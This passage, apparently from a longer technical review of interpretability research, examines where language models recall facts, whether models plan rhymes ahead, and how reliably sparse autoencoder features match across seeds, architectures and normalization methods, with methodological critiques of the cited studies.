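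Distillation is an unlikely cause, because the distilled models mostly kept the pattern of the Qwen or Llama model they started from, even though they all learned from R1. The difference must therefore arise mainly in pretraining. Training data is an obvious candidate. So is chance, which nobody has ruled out by comparing two Qwen or two Llama models that differ only in seed.

The noise may also affect models differently. Its standard deviation is three times that of the embeddings, so it makes the vectors at the subject's tokens about 3.2 times as long. Normalization then reduces the influence of whatever the early layers add. How long this lasts depends on the size of those additions relative to the embeddings, which varies between models. Meng and colleagues found their GPT results robust to other noise settings, but Choe and colleagues used only one setting.

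*Too Late to Recall* (2025) found a more uniform result using attribution patching, a gradient-based estimate of activation patching, without noise. The same two sites appeared in every language model tested. One consists of both MLP and attention layers early in the network, at the subject's tokens, and the other consists of middle and late layers at the end of the prompt. The early site was missing when vision-language models built on these language models received the subject as an image. Where recall happens therefore depends on the form of the input as well as on the network.

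Choe and colleagues recommend targeting attention more than MLPs when editing facts in Qwen. Their severing results, however, are a reason to try the MLPs first. Comparing the two kinds of edit on the same facts would show which works better.

### Planning a rhyme at the line break

The claim about rhyme comes from a 2025 study in which Anthropic's researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". It could have picked the rhyme only when it reached the end of the line, or planned ahead by choosing "rabbit" first and writing the line to end with it.

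The researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network that replaces the model's MLPs with sparse, more interpretable features. Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers then suppressed these features and injected one for "green", intervening on one token at a time. Only the intervention at the line break changed the final word. In a test on 25 poems, the model ended its line with the word injected at that point 70% of the time. The researchers found features for planned words in about half of the poems they examined.

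Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026) point out in *What's the plan?* that outsiders cannot reproduce this result because the model is closed. They can only look for the same mechanism in other models.

### The replication on small open models

In *Planning or Improvisation?* (September 2026), Jacopin repeated the intervention on Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-1.7B. The experiments used publicly available cross-layer transcoders and covered seven combinations of model, transcoder and rhyme. Each prompt was a four-line poem that stopped just before the last rhyme word. For example, one prompt ended "And found a hidden passage", and Jacopin tried to make the model continue with "around" instead of a word that rhymes with "about".

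As in Haiku, the intervention curve was flat at every token except one. But the peak was at the last token of the prompt in six combinations and one token earlier in the seventh, never at a line break. At the peak, the injected word's probability reached 0.48 in Gemma and 0.85 in Llama, but at most 0.009 in the Qwen3 models.

A single sharp peak at the last token is weak evidence for planning. Jacopin also injected random features, and most of these also had their largest effect at the last token, where they promoted their own words, though to probabilities of at most about 0.003. An intervention there has the shortest path to the output, so we should expect such a peak when the prompt stops right before the word in question.

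Jacopin also found no sign of the planned-word features, after checking every active feature at the line breaks and counting those that promote the coming rhyme. In Gemma, these made up 0.00% of active features at line breaks and 0.28% at ordinary tokens within a line. In Llama, the shares were 1.02% and 2.06%.

For a fairer comparison with Haiku, Jacopin had the model write the whole line by ending the prompts at the line break and intervening there. This produced 8,640 lines across all conditions. In Gemma, the injected word "around" became the *first* word of the new line in 703 of 720 cases. A typical result was "Around the town, she went about", which still ends on the prompt's original rhyme.

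The number of Gemma lines ending in the injected rhyme group rose from 21 to 38 out of 720, but most of the rise came from lines ending in "around". Without those, the counts were 17 and 23, a difference that could easily be chance. Jacopin also reports that the count fell from 17 to 0 among lines that didn't contain "around" anywhere, and infers that steering removed rhymes the model would have produced by itself. That inference doesn't hold, because only 17 steered lines lacked the word, and at the normal rate fewer than one such rhyme would be expected among them.

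In one experiment without a transcoder, Jacopin took pairs of poems identical except for the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. He copied the whole residual stream at the line break, at every layer, from one poem into the other and had Gemma 2 2B generate the fourth line. The line took the other poem's rhyme in 11 of 1,260 cases, compared with 4 without patching. The number should have been far higher if the line break alone carried the rhyme.

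### The last word of the line, and larger models

The patching experiment left the original rhyme word in place just before the line break, so every later token could still get information about the rhyme by attending to that word directly.

Evidence from other models suggests that this route matters. Maar and colleagues studied 23 Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen3 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They averaged a model's activations over lines ending in one sound, such as "-ight", subtracted the average for another sound, and added the difference at a single token. Adding it at the last word of the first line changed the rhyme in all the models, but adding it at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Even in Gemma 3 27B, the model could still rhyme and plan well when they blocked attention to either token alone, but not when they blocked attention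 to both.

However, changing the sound of the last word would change the rhyme whether the model plans or improvises, because the rhyme depends on that word. Success there therefore does not show planning, and the evidence for a plan has to come from the words between that word and the rhyme.

The results conflict on whether the words before a rhyme lead up to it. Maar and colleagues removed the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. Every model produced the right rhyme more often than chance, so the rest of the second line had been leading up to it. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, used a stricter test on Qwen3 models with up to 14 billion parameters. They steered each model towards a new rhyme and let it write the line. The new wording made that rhyme almost no easier to reach than the original wording did.

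Both results make sense if the preparation happens late in the line. A phrase such as "bathed in golden" is enough to bring back "light", even if everything before it ignored the rhyme. In the larger Qwen3 models, Hanna and Ameisen traced features that detect the approaching end of a line and make the model attend back to the end of the first line to retrieve the rhyming sound. Maar and colleagues found two attention heads with a similar role in the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B. These heads attend to the first line's last word and the line break throughout the second line, but mostly affect the prediction near the second line's end. Copying their steered outputs into an unsteered run recovered 59% to 93% of the steering effect in four examples. Gemma 2 has sandwich norm and GeGLU, while Qwen3 has QK-norm and SwiGLU, so this late lookup does not seem tied to one design.

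Scale is the best-supported reason why Jacopin, whose models had at most 2.6 billion parameters, found no planned words. When Maar and colleagues steered towards a specific word, "light" or "night", instead of a sound, its probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma 3 27B. Hanna and Ameisen saw a similar trend on a simpler task, completing "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an accountant". The model has to represent "accountant" in advance to choose "an" over "a". Only the 14-billion-parameter model did so reliably, although strengthening the "accountant" features also helped the models with 4 and 8 billion parameters.

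Model size does not fully explain the difference, since steering at the line break worked in Gemma 2 9B but had little effect in Qwen3 32B. Sandwich norm and GeGLU are not sufficient to produce a pronounced effect, because other Gemma models have both without showing one. Anthropic has not published Haiku's architecture, so outside researchers cannot tell which of its parts differ from those of the open models.

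The tools affected the size of the results. In Qwen3-0.6B, swapping one injected feature for another raised the injected word's probability from 3.5 times its normal level to 33,860 times. Jacopin also chose features by the words they promote, whereas Anthropic's team traced them back from the model's output. His method favours features that make the model output a word immediately, which may be why "around" came first in the line. The patching experiment avoids this problem but covers only the line break in Gemma 2 2B.

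### Reading a failed replication

Some replications fail only because of errors in the code. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) examined 30 interpretability projects, 20 by AI agents and 10 by people. More than 90% failed at least one reproducibility check, often because of missing packages or mismatched array shapes. Errors can also produce a false success. Jacopin's earlier code read the transcoder's input from the wrong point in the layer and showed three rhyme features active at the last token. When the input was read from the correct point, all three features were exactly zero.

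Even if the code is right, the method may not transfer to a new model. The best check for this is a positive control, a case in the new model where the method ought to work. Jacopin's injected features pass such a test in Gemma and Llama, where they produce their word when applied next to the output. The suppression half of his intervention fails it, because the features he suppressed were already inactive at the token where the intervention worked. His experiments therefore never tested the effect of removing an active plan.

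It is easier to show that a mechanism has moved than that a different one has replaced it, provided that researchers apply the same intervention everywhere and not just at the original site. Maar and colleagues did this for rhyme, and the intervention worked at the last word of the line but not at the line break. Finding no effect at the original site is much weaker evidence of a different mechanism. To show that the mechanism is different, researchers have to identify the new computation.

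One more experiment could come close to settling how Qwen2.5 recalls facts. Researchers could corrupt the subject and restore the early attention output while keeping the later MLPs at that token frozen in their corrupted state. If the model still fails to give the correct answer, attention was only preparing the input for an MLP lookup, as in GPT-J. If the model recovers the answer, the early attention layers supply the fact themselves, and Qwen2.5 does use a different algorithm from GPT-J.

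## Features compared across models

Attention heads and neurons belong to a particular architecture, so researchers cannot match heads between a transformer and a model without attention. Features are easier to compare, because any network with a residual stream has directions in it. To find features, researchers usually train a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small separate network that rewrites a model's activations as sums of a few directions. The features depend on both the SAE and the model, so these comparisons need two baselines, one from retraining the SAE with a different seed and one from retraining the model with a different seed.

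### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE reads an activation vector $x$, gives each of its features a strength, and uses the strengths to rebuild $x$. Leaving out one bias,

$$f_i(x)=\text{ReLU}(w_i\cdot x+b_i),\qquad \hat x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,d_i.$$

The encoder direction $w_i$ and the bias $b_i$ determine when feature $i$ is active. The decoder direction $d_i$ is what the feature adds to the reconstruction $\hat x$. An SAE usually has several times as many features as dimensions, and training pushes it to use only a few at a time. One method adds an L1 penalty, proportional to the sum of the strengths, to the reconstruction error. A TopK SAE instead keeps the $k$ largest strengths and sets the rest to zero.

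### Three ways to match features

Researchers can match features across two models by running both on the same text and looking for pairs of features whose activations rise and fall together. This works even if the models have different widths. But two features can be active on the same words and have different effects on the output, and with several hundred thousand candidates, the best match can correlate well by chance.

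Comparing features by their decoder directions requires only the weights. Two features match if the cosine similarity between their directions, $d_i$ and $d_j$, is high. This makes sense for two SAEs trained on the same model, but separately trained models need not use the same coordinates, so equivalent features could point in unrelated directions.

A third option is to compare the geometry of whole sets of features or activations, allowing for a rotation or other linear map between them. Canonical correlation analysis, for example, finds the linear combinations of two sets of measurements that correlate best. It can show that two models hold the same information, but not that any single feature has a counterpart in the other model.

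In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Universal Feature Spaces Across Large Language Models* (2024), Michael Lan and colleagues paired features from different models by correlated activity, then measured how similarly the paired features were arranged in each model. They found high similarity. The model pairs included Pythia-70M with Pythia-160M, which differ mainly in size, and the first Gemma 2B with Gemma 2 2B. The two Gemma models both use RMSNorm and GeGLU but differ in normalization placement, attention, depth and training method.

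None of these measures tests whether matched features have the same function. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) tested this for SAEs trained on a vision model, by checking whether the ablation of a feature carries over to its match in a second SAE. At one layer, the ablation did not carry over for 208 of 512 pairs with strongly matching decoder directions.

### A transformer and Mamba

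Wang and colleagues matched features by their activity when they compared Pythia-160M with a Mamba model of similar size. They trained a separate SAE with 24,576 features on the residual stream after each block, which gave 12 SAEs for Pythia and 24 for Mamba. They then searched all of Mamba's layers for the best match to each Pythia feature, using a million tokens.

| What the Pythia features were matched to | Average best correlation |
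|---|---|
| New SAEs on the same Pythia model | 0.806 |
| SAEs on a Pythia model with another seed | 0.725 |
| SAEs on Mamba | 0.681 |
| Random features, equally sparse | Below 0.2 |

Two sets of SAEs trained on the same model score only 0.806, so the largest shortfall comes from the SAEs themselves. Changing the model's seed lowers the score by another 0.08, about twice as much as changing the architecture. The effect of changing the architecture may be slightly understated, because Mamba's 24 SAEs provide twice as many candidates for a good match as Pythia's 12. Matching single neurons instead of SAE features gave an average score of only 0.291.

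For more than 60% of Pythia's features, the best match in Mamba scored within 0.05 of the best match in the other Pythia model. Matching features were also at similar relative depths. For example, a feature in layer 4 of Pythia's 12 usually had its counterpart around layer 8 of Mamba's 24.

The average combines very different scores for simple and complex features. Features with a correlation near 1 mostly respond to single tokens, such as a punctuation mark or a prefix. More complex features typically score between 0.3 and 0.8, because two features for the same theme can respond most strongly to different examples. Below about 0.2, most features have no clear meaning. Wang and colleagues therefore could not identify any feature that exists in only one of the two architectures. A low score might mean that the feature is missing from the other model or that it is abstract.

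They also traced how Mamba performs induction (predicting B after "A B … A"). Patching Mamba's running state just before the second A had by far the largest effect in layer 17. In that layer, the short convolution combines A and B and writes the pair into the state, and the second A then retrieves B. A transformer does the same with a previous-token head and an induction head. Oddly, Mamba writes the pair one token late, at the position after B, similar to the shift Ensign and Garriga-Alonso found for names.

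The algorithm therefore persists, at a coarse level, without attention heads. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that the match is qualitative, because they did not measure how similar the two circuits are.

### How much features depend on the seed

Estimates of how many features recur when only the SAE's seed changes vary widely. EleutherAI trained two SAEs on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions both had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with those of its match in the other SAE. By this measure, 53% of features were shared. Gonçalo Paulo and Nora Belrose reported a figure of about 30% for Llama 3 8B.

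In their position paper, Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, argue that researchers should treat consistency between runs as a basic requirement for SAEs. Otherwise, they have to interpret the features again after every run, and cannot tell a property of the model from an accident of training. As a measure they propose the average cosine under the best one-to-one matching $\pi$ of the $F$ features in two SAEs,

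$$\frac1F\max_\pi\sum_i\big|\cos(d_i,d'_{\pi(i)})\big|.$$

TopK SAEs scored about 0.80 on language-model activations. On synthetic data with 16 known features, they scored 0.97, compared with 0.63 for SAEs with an L1 penalty. The score averages good matches with poor ones, so 0.80 does not mean that 80% of the features are shared. It also uses an absolute value, so it counts features with opposite decoder directions as a match. Because SAE feature strengths are never negative, such features push the reconstruction in opposite directions.

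Paulo and Belrose found the reverse ranking, with TopK SAEs less consistent than those with an L1 penalty. *Ablating Archetypes* (Brzozowski and Chung, 2026) does not resolve this conflict but describes two ways to get a misleadingly high score.

Two SAEs can appear to agree because they started from the same decoder. The archetypal SAE had looked very stable across runs, but its runs all began with identical decoder directions, and in Brzozowski and Chung's tests those directions stayed identical throughout. When they gave each run its own random start, the average cosine distance between two runs fell only to 0.35 after 50 million tokens, compared with 0.17 for ordinary TopK SAEs.

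Leaving the average activation in the data can inflate the cosine similarity between features. If all the activations lie far from zero on the same side, vectors derived from them have high cosine similarity whatever else they represent. In Pythia-160M, the centres of clusters of activations had an average cosine similarity of 0.362 with one another, and subtracting the mean reduced it to 0.002.

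Two SAEs may have found similar things even if their individual features differ. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) reports that the space spanned by one SAE's features closely approximates the space spanned by another's, even for features that don't recur individually. In two dimensions, for example, one SAE could use the directions north and east and another north-east and south-east. Both pairs span the same plane, although no direction in one pair has a cosine similarity above 0.71 with a direction in the other.

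### Directions that match while the SAE fails to transfer

*Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026) compared nine Pythia-70M models trained from different seeds. At intermediate layers, about 98% or more of the features in one model's SAE matched a feature in another model's SAE with a cosine above 0.5 between their decoder directions. The cosine between each feature and its closest match averaged 0.91 to 0.93, so by this measure the models have nearly the same features.

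McCann then ran the first model's SAE on the activations of the others. Explained variance is 1 for a perfect reconstruction and 0 for always guessing the average activation. From the third layer on, it was negative. McCann next looked for the rotation that best lines up the two models' activations on the same text,

$$R=\arg\min_{O\ \text{orthogonal}}\|A_2O-A_1\|,$$

where each row of $A_1$ and $A_2$ is the centred activation at one token. After this rotation, the same SAE explained 85% to 99% of the variance.

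It makes sense that models trained from two different seeds need a rotation to align their residual streams, because a pre-norm model's outputs do not determine the stream's orientation. The rotations McCann found looked random. Their average distance from the identity matrix was 31.99, compared with $\sqrt{2\cdot512}=32$ for a random rotation in 512 dimensions.

The matching decoder directions are harder to explain. McCann's account is that the decoders agree while the encoder reads from a rotated frame. But if the second model's activations are a rotated copy of the first's, then a good SAE for the second model needs rotated decoder directions as well:

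$$R'\hat x=\sum_i f_i(x)\,R'd_i,$$

where $R'$ is the rotation from the first model to the second. A random rotation in 512 dimensions would leave each feature with a best cosine of only about 0.16 among 4,096 candidates, far below 0.92.

A shared random initialization could explain both results. If all the SAEs started with the same random decoder and training barely changed it, their decoder directions would match regardless of what the models had learned. The encoders would still adapt to their own model's activations, so each encoder would fail on another model until a rotation aligned the activations. This is possible because *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) found that SAEs performed strongly even when each decoder direction had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random initial direction.

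Two decoders that drifted independently from the same initial weights would have a cosine similarity of 0.92 if each kept a similarity of about 0.96 with those weights. McCann's Pythia SAEs trained on only 65,536 tokens of text, so they may well have stayed that close. McCann does not state whether the SAEs shared their initial weights. Retraining them from different initial weights would test this and take little compute. If shared initial weights explain the agreement, the 98% figure is almost no evidence about the models.

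The recovery after rotation is also weaker evidence for shared features than it seems. In McCann's smaller test model, an SAE explained 94% to 98% of the variance of random noise with the same mean and covariance as real activations. A high score can therefore reflect a match in mean and covariance even if the features differ. Comparing when features are active is more informative. After rotation, the activation strengths of the same SAE feature in two Pythia models had an average correlation of 0.25 to 0.44, up from nearly zero. Depending on the layer, 15% to 51% of features had a correlation above 0.5. Some features evidently carry over between seeds once the coordinates are aligned, but many do not clearly carry over.

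Rotation also helped an SAE transfer between two checkpoints from the same training run. An SAE trained on the final Pythia-70M checkpoint scored −0.86 on the step-3,000 checkpoint without rotation and 0.73 with it. McCann's summary, *Features of SAEs are universal*, calls this the most doubtful result because it covers only one layer and one pair of checkpoints.

### One large direction and the features it creates

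Massive activations, which are extreme values in a few channels at a few tokens, cause a different problem. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained SAEs on the middle layers of ten models from the GPT-2, Pythia, Qwen2.5, Llama 3.1 and Gemma 2 families. In each model, the first principal component accounted for between 70% and 99.9% of the variance.

A TopK SAE can rebuild this direction in many equally good ways. Suppose the activation is $(6,0,0)$, where the first entry is along the large direction. One feature along $(1,0,0)$ can rebuild it with a strength of 6. Two features along $(0.6,0.8,0)$ and $(0.6,-0.8,0)$ can too, each with a strength of 5, because their second entries cancel. Another seed might use $(0.6,0,0.8)$ and $(0.6,0,-0.8)$. Both pairs rebuild the same vector, but the cosine between a feature from one pair and a feature from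 the other is 0.36, so the features don't match.

Delisle and Tan call such features tiles. Each SAE had 38 to 106 of them, about 1% of its active features, and at most 2.6% of tiles recurred in another run. Yet they dominated rankings of the most important features. Removing one feature from the first pair leaves $(3,\pm4,0)$, which adds a signal of size 4 in a direction where there should be none. In four models, removing only the part of a top feature that lies outside the large direction did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature.

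The large direction also makes reconstructions look better than they are. If it holds a share $w_1$ of the variance and the SAE rebuilds it almost perfectly, then

$$\text{total error}\approx(1-w_1)\times\text{error outside the large direction}.$$

The SAEs for Qwen2.5 7B explained 99.96% of the total variance but missed 33% of the variance outside the large direction. Most of the information about the text would be outside that direction.

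To avoid this, Delisle and Tan subtracted the large direction before training the SAE and added it back to the SAE's output. In the affected models, the share of the 50 most important features that recurred in another run rose from 4–39.5% to 73–99.5%. Reconstruction outside the large direction improved in every model, by up to a third. For existing SAEs, leaving the tiles out of the ranking worked nearly as well. The share of *all* features that recurred stayed between 44% and 68%, so massive activations explain why the top of the ranking was unstable, but not why around half of all features fail to recur.

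### How normalization can look like a difference in features

Eight of Delisle and Tan's models show how a comparison of normalization methods could go wrong, although the two did not set out to make one. The last two columns give the share of the 50 most important features that recurred in another run, for two kinds of SAE.

| Model | Normalization | Variance in largest direction | TopK | L1 penalty |
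|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | RMSNorm, pre-norm | 99.9% | 6% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | LayerNorm, pre-norm | 97.0% | 6% | 100% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RMSNorm, pre-norm | 96.9% | 56% | 97% |
| Pythia-1.4B | LayerNorm, pre-norm | 96.4% | 10% | 99% |
| Pythia-6.9B | LayerNorm, pre-norm | 95.7% | 10% | 97% |
| Pythia-160M | LayerNorm, pre-norm | 93.4% | 9% | 97% |
| Gemma 2 2B | RMSNorm, sandwich | 78.1% | 81% | 97% |
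| Gemma 2 9B | RMSNorm, sandwich | 70.0% | 90% | 95% |

With TopK SAEs, 6% of the most important features recur in GPT-2 and 81% to 90% in Gemma 2. The gap disappears with an L1 penalty, which is 10 for the two-feature solution and 6 for the single feature. The gap therefore reflects how TopK SAEs handle a dominant direction more than which concepts the models represent, and it is not good evidence that Gemma 2's architecture produces more stable features.

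Sandwich norm probably contributes to Gemma 2's smaller dominant direction, since it greatly reduced the largest activation in the seven-billion-parameter training runs. So changing the normalization could change which features an SAE finds, even if the model still represented the same concepts.

The normalization formula alone does not predict the TopK results. GPT-2 and Qwen2.5 have the same low rate despite using different formulas, while Llama 3.1 differs from Qwen2.5 by 50 percentage points even though both use the same formula. Llama's massive activations occur mainly at the first token. Excluding that position reduced the largest direction's share from 97% to 3% in Llama, but only to 99.7% in Qwen2.5.

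It also matters whether the SAE receives activations before or after normalization. OpenAI's SAEs for GPT-2 normalize each activation first. For the same SAE, the error outside the large direction was 1.03 times the total error in the normalized activations and 10.9 times in the original activations.

Matching features by activity could also lead to the opposite mistake, pairing features that are unrelated. Correlations depend heavily on extreme values, so two unrelated features that are both very strong at the first token might correlate highly. Wang and colleagues' main comparison of Pythia and Mamba used an L1 penalty, which should have limited the problem.

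### Comparing algorithmic cores instead of single features

If features depend so much on the SAE, one could compare something larger than a feature. *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) proposes comparing algorithmic cores, which are small subspaces that are necessary and sufficient for a model to perform a task. To find a core, Schiffman collects a layer's activations in a matrix $H$ and the gradients of the task's outputs with respect to those activations in a matrix $J$. The singular value decomposition of $HJ^\top$ ranks directions by how much they both vary between inputs and affect the outputs. Two ablations then test whether the model can still perform the task with only the core, and whether it fails without it.

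In a first experiment, three one-layer transformers learned to predict sequences generated by a four-symbol Markov chain, in which each symbol depends only on the one before it. Each transformer had a three-dimensional core in its 64-dimensional residual stream. The cores were nearly at right angles to one another, yet their canonical correlations were about 0.99. A linear map fitted to the changes from one step to the next also recovered the Markov chain's eigenvalues.

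These agreements are less surprising than they look, because the task only requires a network to represent which of the four symbols came last. Four points that don't lie in one plane span three dimensions, and some linear map turns any such arrangement exactly into any other. Neither canonical correlation nor the eigenvalues change under such a map. Two networks that store the last symbol in completely different ways would therefore still agree on both measures.

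The tests on language models are more informative. Schiffman used six: GPT-2 Small, Medium and Large, Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. For subject–verb agreement, each model had a one-dimensional core in its late layers. Schiffman measured performance as the probability that a plural subject gives a stronger preference for plural verbs than a singular subject does, so 0.5 is chance. Performance was at least 0.91 with only the core kept, at most 0.25 with the core removed, and at most 0.10 with the activation along the core reversed. For the prompt "The key next to the cabinets", the reversal lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

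The models' positions along their cores also agreed across sentences, with correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 within GPT-2 and 0.62 to 0.94 in comparisons involving other families. So all six models, with LayerNorm or RMSNorm and with or without gating, end up with one controllable value for singular or plural. This doesn't show that they find the subject in the same way, because a core in a late layer could look the same whichever neurons produced it. In Llama 3.1 8B, Arora and colleagues needed about 200 gated neurons to account for the same preference.

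Schiffman's second task was indirect object identification, which used sentences about Mary and John. A core at the last token could control the answer, but removing it barely reduced performance. Removing both this core and a second one at the repeated name brought performance down towards chance, to between 0.53 and 0.69. Keeping only the two cores preserved the behaviour, and reversing either one reversed the answer. Together they had 16 to 143 dimensions.

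A linear map from the core at the repeated name to the core at the last token predicted how the second core would respond to a change in the first, explaining 77% of the response on average. A map from another model explained 60% when the two models' activations were aligned, and none when the alignment was shuffled.

These results extend the evidence about that circuit to three models with RMSNorm and gated MLPs. The replications in GPT-2 Medium and Pythia covered only models with LayerNorm and ungated MLPs. In all six models, information about the repeated name passes to the last token and determines the answer there. Schiffman did not look for the individual attention heads, so the finding covers only a coarse version of the algorithm. The language-model results also lack a seed baseline. If the map carried over between two GPT-2 models with different seeds no better than it does between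 families, architecture would make little difference to it.

### Has any comparison isolated normalization or gating?

None of the feature comparisons described here changes only LayerNorm to RMSNorm, or only GELU to SwiGLU. Pythia and Mamba differ in their whole design, and Schiffman's six models also differ in size, training data and tokenizer. Baselines that compare different seeds of one architecture do not vary normalization or gating.

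Most Pythia features match Mamba's about as well as they match another Pythia model's. Mamba multiplies the output of its state-space component by a SiLU gate, while Pythia's MLPs use GELU without a gate, so those features cannot depend on an ungated GELU layer. Converting a trained LayerNorm model to RMSNorm is an algebraic change that only removes the mean from its residual stream, so an SAE trained on the centred activations works unchanged on the converted model. No one has tested whether two models *trained* with the different formulas would learn the same features.

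Differences between models are much harder to attribute to a particular cause. *What, Where, and How* (Wilam, 2026) recorded which MLP outputs in two coding models respond consistently to 58 concepts in Python and 57 in Rust, such as loops and imports. Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and DeepSeek-Coder 6.7B had largely similar rankings of concepts by number of dedicated units, with rank correlations of 0.64 and 0.67. But the concept-specific signal was clearest around layers 17 to 19 in the Qwen model and in layers 6 and 7 in the DeepSeek model. Both models use SwiGLU, so a shift of more than ten layers can occur without any change in gating. Wilam notes that two models are too few to tell which of their other differences caused the shift.
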